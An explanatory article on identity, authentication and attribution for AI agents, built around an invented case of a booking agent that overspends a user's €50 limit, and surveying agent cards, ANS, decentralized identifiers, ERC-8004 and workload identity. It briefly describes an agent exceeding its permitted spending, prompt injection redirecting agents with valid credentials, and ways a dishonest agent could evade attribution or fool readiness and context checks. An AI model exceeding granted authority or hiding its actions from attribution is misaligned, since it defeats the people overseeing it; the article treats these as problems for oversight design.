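# Identity, authentication and attribution for AI agents

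## What is being identified when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software, such as browsing, buying or writing code, with limited human direction. Agents act on other people's computers, and often with other people's money, so those who deal with an agent want to know what it is, who it is acting for and who is responsible for what it does. Work on this problem takes its tools from computer security, where engineers have long had to identify users and servers, and many of its proposed institutions from company law and banking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the aim as establishing which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what permission. This information lets people check an agent before dealing with it, trace its actions afterwards and intervene when it malfunctions.

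All of this presupposes that "which agent" has an answer. Often it has several.

### A disputed flight change

In an invented case, Ana has a plane ticket for Friday and asks an assistant on her phone to move it to Saturday for no more than €50 extra. A company she subscribes to runs the assistant on a model it rents from an AI developer. The assistant starts a second agent, the booking agent, to deal with the airline. The airline receives a request to change the flight, carries it out and charges Ana's card €400. Ana says she never agreed to that, and her bank reverses the charge. The airline now wants to know who made the request and who owes the €400.

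"Who did it?" has at least four true answers here, and they are useful for different things.

In one sense the model acted, because a trained network produced the booking agent's decisions. If that network tends to lose track of price limits, every agent that runs on it has the same fault, and the remedy is for the developer to repair or recall the model. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes the economic version of this point, that when many AI entities run on one model, a single defect can cause harm across all of them at once.

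Naming the model doesn't stop a booking agent that may still be working on Ana's hotel, though. To stop it, the airline needs to identify the instance, meaning one particular running agent with its own user and history. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that starts to malfunction across many websites. Each site can block the agent locally, but it can continue elsewhere. If the sites can report the same instance to the company that runs it, the company can shut down that instance without stopping other customers' agents.

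A complaint about an agent has to go to its deployer, the organisation or person that runs it. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) recounts a Canadian case in which a passenger relied on wrong fare information from an airline's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for the information on its website. The passenger knew whose chatbot it was, but Ana's airline has to find out which company sent the booking agent before it can complain.

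Redress depends on what Ana, the principal (the person on whose behalf the agent acts), told the agent to do. She probably owes the money if her instruction covered a €400 fare, and she may have a claim if it did not. Nobody can settle that without knowing which customer's instruction led to the request.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call the tie between an AI's act and a human principal "thin" identity. They argue that the law will also need "thick" identity, which would sort agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, because people can take due care and still fail to foresee or supervise what an agent decides, much as a shop chain cannot prevent every crime by an employee. In such cases, they argue, the law should be able to put pressure on the agent itself, and a penalty on the wrong agent deters nothing. They also quote the legal scholar Jack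 Balkin's older, opposing view that the only real question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. The older view seems enough for Ana's €400. Thick identity would matter more for an agent that runs for months with its own funds. It is also far harder to establish than thin identity, because agents swarm, copy themselves and swap parts, and researchers have little ability to infer an agent's goals from its internal workings.

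### Four checks that can come apart

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists separate questions about identification, authentication, authorization and auditing. These topics are worth keeping separate because people conflate them in practice.

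Identification means picking out which entity is meant, usually by an identifier, which is a name or number that refers to only one entity. Authentication means checking that an entity is the one it claims to be. NIST's *Glossary* describes this as proof that the claimant possesses and controls something tied to an account, such as a key. Authorization means deciding what an authenticated entity may do. Attribution, which auditing supports, means establishing after the fact which agent, deployer and principal were behind an action.

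If the booking agent's request carries only the name of Ana's assistant, the airline has an identifier but no authentication, since any program can send the same name. If the request carries proof that it came from the assistant's company, authentication succeeds, but Ana's €50 limit may not have reached the booking agent, so that a genuine agent did something nobody had allowed. If a thief copies the booking agent's access code, the code still permits flight changes, but the airline grants one to the wrong party.

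Attribution can fail even when every authentication check succeeds. By the time the airline complains, the booking agent has stopped running. If the company kept no record linking the agent to Ana's chat, the booking can be traced only to the company. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a task spread over thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Attribution can also succeed without authentication, since an airline that authenticated nothing may still reach Ana through her card number.

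Booth and colleagues plan to begin with agents inside a single enterprise, where the organisation controls both the agents and the systems they access, and to address outside agents from untrusted sources later. Ana's airline faces the second, harder case. As the relying party, it receives a request and must decide whether to trust it, but it controls nothing on the sender's side.

### Where one instance ends

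Of the four answers, only the instance needs a definition. Chan and colleagues say that an instance corresponds to a context window (the text available to the model) and an initial user, which for most purposes means one chat session. A longer definition in their appendix refers to a user and a history of interaction, and allows the user to be a person, a group or another piece of software. Under that definition, the booking agent is an instance in its own right, with the assistant as its user.

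The reason for this division is causal. The same model can behave quite differently in two chats because one user gave strange instructions or an attacker hijacked one of the chats. What an agent does next depends on what happened earlier in its own chat, but normally not on what happened in a stranger's chat, unless the two agents interact or act on the same thing, such as a bank account.

The definition gives some odd results, however, when software histories fork. If Ana dislikes a suggestion and presses the button for a new reply, she creates a new instance, because the conversation could now continue from either reply without one branch affecting the other. Few users would think they had changed assistants. When software merges two instances into one that draws on both histories, Chan and colleagues count the merged one as new, because the originals can keep running beside it. They tentatively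 suggest that a saved chat Ana reopens next week should keep its old identifier, so that any record of past incidents stays attached. If the developer fine-tunes the system (trains it further on new data), the part of the identifier that names the system should change. They acknowledge that their working definition doesn't cover memory that carries over from one chat to another.

Identification is also difficult when the model changes mid-conversation. Chan and colleagues hold that the change calls for a new system identifier. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a philosophical account by Beckmann and Butlin in which the change ends the instance, even though the user sees a single unbroken chat.

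Chan and colleagues observe in a footnote that if each identifier links to those of its ancestors, different ways of drawing the boundary are equivalent, because the relevant history stays reachable. For the airline, then, it hardly matters whether the assistant and the booking agent count as one agent or two, provided a link between them survives. But these links are fragile. A user can paste an old conversation into a new chat, or connect two instances in private software, and the deployer may never notice.

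### What existing credentials describe

Engineers already issue several kinds of identity document to software, but these do not exactly match the four answers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) sorts them into four types.

| Type | What it represents | Typical artifact | Lifetime | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained weights, architecture and provenance | Model card, hash of the weights | Until retraining | The network behind the booking agent |
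| Agent | A configured deployment: instructions, persona, tools | Agent card, hash of the system prompt | A session or task | The booking agent's set-up |
| Workload | A running process or service | Short-lived certificate or token | Ephemeral | The process that contacted the airline |
| Delegated | Authority derived from a person or organisation | Access token | As long as the grant | Ana's permission to change the flight |

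A hash is a short string computed from a file so that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same string. A system prompt is the standing text that sets an agent's role and limits. A model card describes a model's training data, intended use and test results, but Otsuka and colleagues note that it is only a disclosure and does not guarantee that the model running is the one on the card.

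The model row matches the model answer, but no row is specific to the instance. Ana's assistant and her neighbour's may have identical instructions, so a hash of those instructions cannot distinguish them. A workload credential distinguishes running processes, but a conversation can move between machines and even data centres, and one process need not correspond to one customer. An identifier for the instance has to record a particular user and history, which neither the hash nor the credential captures.

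The deployer and the user have no rows either, because they are companies and people, and credentials only lead back to them. A workload credential normally leads to the deployer, whose systems arranged for it, and a delegated grant leads to whoever gave the permission. Otsuka and colleagues concede that the delegated type is not the same kind of category as the others, since a model, an agent or a workload can each carry a grant.

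Other papers divide identity differently. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) also has four layers, but one of them is behaviour, which none of the documents in the table records. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, describes three designs instead of layers. An agent's identity can extend the account that a company gives any internal service, derive from a user's session, or be a portable identifier for each instance. The paper predicts that companies will start with the first design, the service account. From that account alone, Ana's airline would learn which company's software called, but little about Ana.

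### Why a passport is the wrong model

An officer at the gate can identify Ana by comparing her face with a photograph, and the same woman then boards the plane. Otsuka and colleagues list several ways in which an agent differs. It has no body, only weights, instructions and credentials, all of which can change. Anyone who holds the weights can run many copies at once. Its working context resets often, and identical inputs can produce different outputs, so its behaviour is not stable enough to identify it. In an attack called prompt injection, hostile text on a web page can redirect an agent while all its credentials stay valid.

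An agent also has no legal standing of its own. Some American states have written this into law. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, with bills pending elsewhere. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds Tennessee, which The Regulatory Review lists as pending. In Delaware, by contrast, a draft bill would let an agent run a company, own assets and file lawsuits, though a person or organisation behind the company would have to keep it adequately funded. The bill is expected to reach lawmakers in January 2027, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*.

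Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineers must design identity systems for agents from first principles, which goes further than their evidence. In their own review of standards, they rate workload credentials, which were developed for ordinary server software, as ready for production. Booth and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that existing identity standards can be applied to agents. However, the passport check assumes that whatever was admitted will be the same thing, with the same intentions, an hour later, and this assumption fails for agents. A closer comparison is a company, which has no body and keeps its registration number even if all its staff change.

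### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Nearly every scheme for identifying agents relies on the same few tools. The basic one is a pair of related keys, which are very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone.

The owner can use the private key to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key produced this signature for exactly this text. If the assistant's company signs "change the flight, maximum €50" and somebody alters the figure in transit, the check fails. The signer will also find it hard to deny the message later. But NIST notes that a signature doesn't keep the message secret or protect against replay, in which an attacker records a signed request and sends it again. The copy is as valid as the original unless the message includes something like a nonce,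 a value that the sender never repeats with the same key. A signature also shows only that somebody used the key, not whether Ana wanted the change.

The airline still has to learn whose key it has, which it can do from a certificate. This is a document in which a certificate authority, an organisation that both sides trust, ties an identifier to a public key and signs the statement with its own private key. The airline doesn't need to have heard of the assistant's company, as long as it trusts the authority.

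A bearer token is simpler and weaker. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes how to use one within OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one program access to an account held elsewhere without sharing the password. The token is a string of characters that the program sends with its request. Anyone who holds the string can use it without proving possession of a key. Programs must therefore send tokens over encrypted connections, and tokens should expire soon, as with the standard's sample token, which lasts one hour.

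If the booking agent presented only a bearer token, the airline can show that the token was valid at the time. It cannot show from the token alone whether the booking agent, the assistant or a thief sent it. Shared API keys, which are passwords for programs, identify the sender even less precisely, because a valid key doesn't show which of the agents sharing it sent a request. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as separate entities with their own identities.

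## How can an agent get a name and credentials that strangers can check?

A certificate ties a name to a key, but somebody still has to choose the name and decide what a stranger can learn from it. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed that each instance of an AI system could carry an ID consisting of an identifier and attributes. An attribute is any information that might matter to whoever deals with the instance, such as the deployer's name, safety test results or a link to a database of past incidents. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance history.

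Chan and colleagues list three attacks that such an ID must withstand. In tampering, somebody alters the ID on its way to the relying party. In ID spoofing, an attacker writes an ID and claims it came from, say, the company behind Ana's assistant. In instance spoofing, the attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. They suggest encrypted connections against tampering, digital signatures against ID spoofing, and a cryptographic link between the ID and the agent's outputs against instance spoofing. None of these defenses ensures that the ID is accurate, because its author may have lied or made a mistake.

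Engineers have since built several schemes that strangers could use. They differ mainly in whether the name comes from a web domain, a key that the agent's owner generates, or an entry on a blockchain.

### Names that start from a web domain

The simplest scheme is a file on a website. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different companies exchange messages, uses this scheme. Google published A2A in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts it. A company that offers an agent over A2A publishes an "agent card" at a fixed address on its own domain. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields, which include the agent's name, version, skills and the address where it takes messages. The card doesn't have to name the provider (the company behind the agent) or include a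 signature.

Anyone who fetches the card directly over an encrypted web connection already knows which domain it came from and that nobody changed it on the way. A signature is useful when the card arrives another way, such as from a directory that keeps copies. AG2's *Card signing*, the manual for an agent-building toolkit, describes software that checks freshly fetched cards and copies from registries and local storage, if the developer has supplied a verifier.

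A valid signature shows that somebody signed exactly this text with a particular key, but not whose key it is or whether the text is true. A company could sign a card that falsely calls its agent a licensed travel broker, and the signature would still be valid. Otsuka and colleagues rate A2A as a partial solution because its signatures protect the card's integrity but the protocol leaves identity and authorization to other systems. A signed card therefore protects against tampering, and also against ID spoofing if the reader knows the right key. It does little against instance spoofing, since the card is a public file that anyone can copy. It also describes an agent that receives requests, whereas Ana's airline wants to know about an agent that sent one.

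The Agent Name Service (ANS) covers senders too. It takes its model from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns names such as example.com into network addresses. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) set out the original idea of a universal directory for agents. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, cut the name down to a version number and a domain, as in ans://v1.4.2.travel.example.com. If the company behind Ana's assistant owned that domain, it would register its booking agent as follows:

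1. The company sends a registration authority the name, the agent's address and a public key. It keeps the private key.
2. The authority checks that the company controls the domain, by asking it to put a particular value in the domain's DNS records or on its website.
3. The authority arranges two certificates. An ordinary web certificate covers the domain, and an identity certificate from a private certificate authority ties the company's key to the full name, including the version.
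4. The authority enters the registration in a transparency log, a public record that allows additions but no changes or deletions.
5. The company publishes DNS records that point to the log entry.

When the booking agent contacts the airline, it presents the identity certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The airline checks the certificate and can consult the log to see whether the registration is still active.

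The log makes it hard for an authority to issue a false registration and later hide it. The log's operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, remains. The operator signs the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the airline recomputes the root from the entry and those hashes. A proof for n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, so 30 are enough for a billion. However, one company may run both the authority and the log, and Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that it could then forge entries with no independent check. Their main remedy is to publish the root regularly on a distributed ledger that the company doesn't control.

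ANS protects well against tampering and against anyone who claims another company's domain, but lookalike domains are harder to deal with. Courtney and colleagues begin with a payment agent about to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a similar domain and holds a valid web certificate for it. Like the certificate, the basic ANS check tests control of the domain, which the attacker has, so they could register the fake agent and pass. An optional extra might expose them, such as a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for an organisation that stays the same whatever domain it uses, but only if somebody checks that the code belongs to the applicant.

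Instance spoofing also remains possible. The name refers to a version of an agent on a domain, so every customer's booking agent may share it. The company has to register a new version whenever it changes the software, but the authority cannot see which software is running. If the company quietly swapped the model, the old certificate would keep working. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of the running software to future work.

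### Identifiers that need no domain

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that its owner can create without asking a central registrar. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardized the format. The owner generates a pair of keys and creates a string, such as did:agent:1234, along with a short public file called a DID document. The document lists the keys authorized for use with the identifier and can include a contact address. Software looks up the string to get the latest version. Some types of DID store the document on a blockchain, while others store it on an ordinary website.

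On its own, a DID lets a stranger check only that the same key holder has come back. To check anything else, the stranger needs verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the DID's holder. The issuer makes and signs the statement, the holder keeps and presents it, and the verifier checks it. In Ana's case, an auditor might issue a credential to the booking agent, which would present it to the airline.

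In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built and timed such a system for agents. The verifier sends a nonce, and the agent signs it together with its credentials. The verifier then looks up the agent's DID document, uses the public key in it to check the signature, and checks the nonce to rule out a replay of an earlier answer. Next, it looks up the issuers' keys and checks each credential's signature, its expiry date and whether it describes this agent. The verifier also checks that every issuer is on its own list of trusted issuers, so the airline would still have to decide which issuers to trust, even though no central body hands out the names.

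These checks stop tampering, ID spoofing, and thieves who have copied the credentials but not the agent's private key. If a thief also has the key, or the owner gives the same key to several copies of the agent, the verifier cannot tell the key's holders apart.

AgentDID gives every agent two pairs of keys. The controller, the person or organisation that sets up the agent, keeps an administrative key that can change the DID document. The agent gets an operational key for everyday signing, and the controller can replace this key if it is stolen. Before an issuer grants credentials, it confirms who the controller is and tests the agent's claims. It can ask the agent for a passage of text and look for the claimed model's watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. It also tries out the tools the agent claims to have and runs standard benchmarks.

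Credentials like these don't show whether the agent is working properly now, so Xu and colleagues add two checks of its current state. In the readiness probe, the verifier gives the agent a small task with a deadline, such as summarising a text, fetching the date with one tool and computing a hash with another. In the context check, both sides hash their record of the conversation, the agent signs its hash, and the verifier compares the two. A mismatch can reveal that the agent has lost track of the conversation after a restart.

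Both checks are better at catching faults than deliberate deception. An agent could pass the probe task to a stronger system and return that system's answer. A dishonest agent that has the transcript can also compute the expected hash and sign it, whatever else is in its memory. The security proof in *AgentDID* treats a false hash as a forged signature, but an agent that holds its own key doesn't need to forge a signature. And if the booking agent had picked up hostile instructions from another website, those instructions would not appear in its conversation with the airline.

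Xu and colleagues ran their tests on a trial version of the Ethereum blockchain. Registering a DID took 15.37 seconds, and they estimate it would cost $0.88 at average prices on the real network. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for blockchain lookups. The readiness probe took about as long because it had to wait for a language model, and the context check took less than a second. The total for these three steps stayed near 13.5 seconds as the number of agent pairs rose from one to 50. With 50 pairs, the system completed 3.25 full checks per second.

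That may be acceptable before a company hires an agent for a week's work, but it would be slow for a booking agent that compares prices on 40 sites. Fifty pairs is also a small test for a system meant to serve millions of agents. The registration fee matters more if every chat gets its own identifier, as Chan and colleagues propose. A company that opened a million chats a day would pay about $880,000 daily. A DID of this type makes more sense for a long-lived agent than for a single instance.

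### A public register on a blockchain

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registers for agents on Ethereum, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from a company that sells blockchain services, reports that two of the registers have been live since January 2026 and now run on more than twenty networks, though the standard is still a draft.

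The identity registry gives an agent a numbered token of the kind people use to trade digital art. The token points to a registration file, which resembles an agent card. Anyone who pays the network's fee can register an agent and describe it however they like. The later text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, acknowledges that the registry cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. The other two registries are meant to help with that. Clients post scores in the reputation registry, but an agent's owner and operators may not rate it. The validation registry would record independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by someone who repeats the task and loses a deposit if they report falsely. According to Singh, the developers have withdrawn the validation registry for rework.

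Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all 173,473 agent registrations on three networks up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and at least one declared service. That is roughly 12,000 agents, and some of their declared services may not work.

The reputation scores have worse problems. Xiong and colleagues found that 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts. Without those accounts' ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no valid rating left. A fake rating typically costs 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. Because the registry sets no scale for scores, an attacker can move an agent's mean rating from m to any target t with a single score of (n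 + 1)t − nm, where n is the number of existing ratings. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and a mean of 99.9, so one score of about −155,000 would bring the mean to zero.

The proposers expect users to count only ratings from reviewers they trust, rather than rely on the plain average, and a rating can include proof of payment. But Xiong and colleagues point out that the services meant to assess reviewers do not exist yet. *AgentValve* (2026), which reports the same data, notes that more than 98% of the ratings have neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. A careful user therefore has little to select from.

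The blockchain gives partial protection against Chan and colleagues' three attacks. It protects the entry from tampering, and only someone with the owner's key, or the key of a person the owner has authorised, can manage it. But an impostor can still register a new token under a well-known company's name. Instance spoofing doesn't require an attack, because an owner can sell a token along with its good ratings, and the buyer can attach it to a different agent. Singh advises users to check for changes of ownership before trusting an agent's history.

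### Lost keys, withdrawn names and responsible parties

| | Agent card | ANS | DID with credentials (AgentDID) | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can create a name? | Anyone with a domain | Anyone with a domain, through a registration authority | Anyone with a key pair and the network fee | Anyone with a blockchain wallet and the network fee |
| What happens after a key is lost? | The owner signs the card with a new key | The owner proves control of the domain again and gets a new certificate | The controller replaces the agent's key, but needs the administrative key to do so | The owner can name a new working wallet, but no office reissues a lost owner's key |
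| Who can withdraw the name? | The owner deletes the card, though copies may survive | The owner, or the authority if the domain changes hands | The controller removes the key from the DID document | The owner can change the file, but the record stays |
| Does it lead to a legally responsible party? | Only through the domain's registrant, unless the card names a provider | Through the registrant, or through an optional organisation code | Only if a trusted issuer vouches for one | Not necessarily |

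The clearest advantage of domains is recovery. A company that loses every key to its agent can still log in to its domain account and start again. In AgentDID, only somebody with an authorised key can change the DID document, so a controller who loses the administrative key can't repair the identifier. The verification steps in *AgentDID* also check whether a credential has expired, but not whether the issuer has withdrawn it early.

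Domains are rented, so if the assistant's company lets travel.example.com lapse, a stranger can register it and inherit whatever trust the name has built up. Courtney and colleagues require the authority to repeat the domain check at every renewal and new version, and to revoke the old registration once it detects a change of control. Their target for detecting a change in the DNS records is 24 hours, which leaves a new owner some time to misuse the name.

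None of the four schemes guarantees that the airline will have a party to hold responsible. An ANS registration with a verified organisation code comes closest, but it would lead the airline to the assistant's company, not to Ana.

### Domain names or decentralized identifiers?

Supporters of domain-based names argue that the infrastructure already exists and that most organisations already own a domain. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, says DNS handles more than 100 million queries per second. In the foundation's announcement of ANS, Wei Chen of the network company Infoblox promises "no proprietary namespace and no gatekeeper".

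That promise is hard to reconcile with how the project currently works. GoDaddy, which sells domains, runs a working ANS registry, described in its *Discover Verified AI Agents*. GoDaddy employees also hold three of the five steering committee seats, according to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. The charter requires an election within 12 months, after which no company may hold half the seats or more.

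Xu and colleagues argue for decentralized identifiers because they expect people to create agents on demand and move them between platforms, and an identity that belongs to one platform would be lost in the move. They also worry that a central service would become a bottleneck, although their own blockchain lookups are slow. A political argument is that a registrar can refuse or cancel a domain, but nobody can stop a person from generating a pair of keys. This matters most to people who run their own agents. Chan and colleagues feared that ID requirements would lock such people out, and suggested a free automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues web certificates. ANS automates its domain check in a similar way, but the applicant still needs a domain.

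Adoption figures aren't directly comparable, because they measure different things. ERC-8004 has far more registrations than working agents. Eleven organisations back the Agent Name Service (ANS), and it has an early deployment in the agent directory of AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project. But ANS's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* still describes its specifications as drafts. A2A's 150 supporters have committed to a way of exchanging messages, but they don't have to sign their agent cards.

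The two approaches also overlap more than their supporters suggest. ANS can include DIDs, and it uses a distributed ledger to protect its log from tampering. In AgentDID, one way an issuer can confirm who controls an agent is to find the controller's DID on a website with verified domain ownership. For a relying party that wants somebody to complain to, a domain is probably the better starting point for now, and verifiable credentials can add what a domain can't show, such as an auditor's findings.

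## How are short-lived, copied and nested agents told apart?

A domain name can lead Ana's airline to the company behind her assistant. The company then has to work out which of its agents changed the flight. That is hard when the agents all log in with one shared key or an employee's account, as they still do at many companies.

### How companies identify their agents now

Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. It comes from a report by Gravitee (2026), a company that sells software for managing agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, published three more surveys: one in February (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) in March, and one in April (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). A different company paid for each survey and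 helped to write the questions.

| Survey | Who paid | Responses | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, February | Strata Identity | 285, in September and October 2025 | 44% use or plan to use static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords; 28% can reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system everywhere |
| Cloud Security Alliance, March | Aembit | 228, in January 2026 | 52% use workload identities, 43% shared service accounts and 31% employees' own identities; 68% can't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's |
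| Cloud Security Alliance, April | Token Security | 418, in January 2026 | 82% found agents they had not known about in the past year; 21% have a formal process for retiring agents |

All three sponsors sell products for the problem their survey describes, and the respondents were IT and security staff who answered online, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The percentages for the three kinds of identity in the Aembit survey also add up to 126%, so some companies must use more than one kind, and a company that uses workload identities may still run fifty agents behind a single one. But the general picture is believable, partly because the Token Security survey offers a way to check what respondents say about themselves. 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, which is hard to reconcile with the 82% who had been surprised by one.

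Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* describes problems with the usual shortcuts. If an agent uses an employee's login, the logs don't separate its actions from the employee's, and nobody can give it less access than the employee has. A service account, which is a login for software, keeps the two separate but usually has no named owner or expiry date.

### Credentials for a running program

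Workload identity replaces the shared key with a short-lived credential that a platform issues automatically to a running program, after checks on where and how it runs. The main open standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), and SPIRE is software that implements it. If the company behind Ana's assistant used SPIRE, its booking agent would get a credential as follows:

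1. An administrator writes a rule in advance. For example, any program that starts from a certain software package in a certain part of the company's system gets the name spiffe://assistant.example/booking.
2. The booking program starts without any password or key, and asks a helper program on the same machine for an identity.
3. The helper, which has already proved to a central server which machine it is on, asks the operating system and the platform about the program. It might check which user account the program runs under and which package it came from.
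4. If the answers match the rule, the server signs a certificate that ties the name to a public key. The program receives the certificate and the private key.
5. The program presents the certificate to other services and proves that it holds the private key. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and the helper fetches a new one before it runs out.

The program can also ask for a signed bearer token, which typically lasts a few minutes.

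This is a large improvement on a shared key. Developers don't have to put a long-lived secret in the program, where somebody could find it, and the program can't choose its own name. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that the check covers the container (the packaged program), not what happens inside it. The certificate therefore stays valid after a prompt injection. One program may also handle 200 customers' chats under the same certificate, so the company has to record a chat number as well to connect the flight change to Ana.

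### Identities from the cloud providers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, began a preview in December 2026 that applies workload identity to agents. Programs on AWS get their permissions by taking on a "role", and many programs can use the same one, so it is hard to tell from the role alone which of thirty agents deleted a file. According to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, the preview distinguishes agents that share a role by giving each workload an identity based on attestation (signed evidence about the running software) from the service that runs it. Companies can use these identities in their access rules and find them in the logs. The workloads can also use SPIFFE certificates or tokens to identify themselves to outside services. So far the preview covers two AWS services, one for running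 containers and one for running agents.

ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) reports that AWS intends to give a verifiable identity to every agent and sub-agent (an agent started by another agent). KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), published a day after the announcement, reports finding no price, general release date or explanation of how the new identities would fit with existing roles. It also warns that an agent with a broad role can still do everything the role allows. Separate identities would help a company find out which agent deleted a file, but wouldn't stop an agent from deleting files if its role allowed it.

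Agents on employees' laptops pose a different problem because they normally use the employee's own login. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates a way to tell the agent from the employee on Apple computers. When coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex start another program, they pass it a session number. Steele's login tool reads this number and sends it to the company's login server. An agent might send the server false information itself, so the tool uses a macOS 27 feature that lets the server check that a message came from an unaltered copy of the tool. The AWS log then contains the employee's name, the agent's name, the session number and the laptop's serial number. If a storage folder is deleted, an engineer can look up which session deleted it.

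Steele describes the detection as best-effort. A malicious agent could remove the session number before starting the login tool and detach the tool from the process that started it. The method is therefore good for tracing an ordinary agent's mistakes but weak against an agent that tries to hide.

Several companies also sell directories meant to answer the simpler question of which agents exist. AWS offers a central directory of agent identities, together with a vault for the tokens that give agents access to users' accounts. Okta, which sells login systems, offers a product that helps companies discover and register agents, including ones they didn't know about. Surveys suggest there is some need for these products. In the Strata-funded survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents, while another 32% had a register that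 was not real-time. Okta has an obvious interest in the subject, but in its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were and what those agents could access.

### A new class of identity, or ordinary workloads?

Vendors disagree about what an agent's entry in such a directory should be. In the survey that Token Security paid for, the company's head, Itamar Apelblat, argues that agents are a new type of identity and that older controls don't work on them. He wants every agent continuously limited to its purpose. AWS's *Understanding workload identities*, by contrast, uses the term "workload identities" for agents, and the December preview covers both agents and ordinary software.

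One argument for a new class is that an agent may try very different things from one run to the next, even under the same identity. An ordinary program does much the same thing each time, so an administrator can work out in advance what access it needs. Kalyanasundaram, who works for the identity software company WSO2, adds that a workload credential on its own shows which service is calling but not on whose behalf. He wants agents to have an accountable owner, permissions that can be narrower than their user's, and a way to suspend them without disrupting their users. He also wants both the agent and the person who delegated the task to be visible to every service the agent contacts.

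None of this requires a new kind of credential, however. Kalyanasundaram argues for a new class of identity but builds it almost entirely from existing parts. He calls workload identity a natural foundation and proposes combining it with a token that names the user. He would store the owner and the model version as extra fields in SCIM, a standard for managing accounts. The current disagreement is about what the directory entry should contain.

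Putting agents in a separate class makes it easier to list them all and require an owner for each. But it can give a false sense of separation if agents and other software share the same underlying systems. Microsoft's Entra ID, a directory of company accounts, has an administrator role for agent identities. Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* reports that the security company Silverfort found a serious flaw in that role. Someone with only that role could become the owner of any service principal (the identity an application uses), add a new credential and log in as that application, even if the application had nothing to do with agents.

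For agents inside one company, an ordinary workload credential and an entry with a named owner are probably enough. Apelblat's limits by purpose would go further, but somebody has to write the purpose down first, which is much easier for an agent that checks invoices than for a general assistant like Ana's.

### Copies, forks, upgrades and merges

Directories work best when each agent remains a single agent. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry and standards bodies, want identity systems that can also handle agents that don't. They say a system should track an agent's ancestry and permissions over time and work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

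Chan and colleagues don't say which identifiers should survive which changes, but their causal definition of an instance suggests an answer. Once two running agents can learn different things and act on them separately, they need separate identifiers. Each new identifier should come with a record of the agent's parent, its start time, and the memory and permissions it received. An investigator can follow these records back to a fault's source and forward to the other agents that have it.

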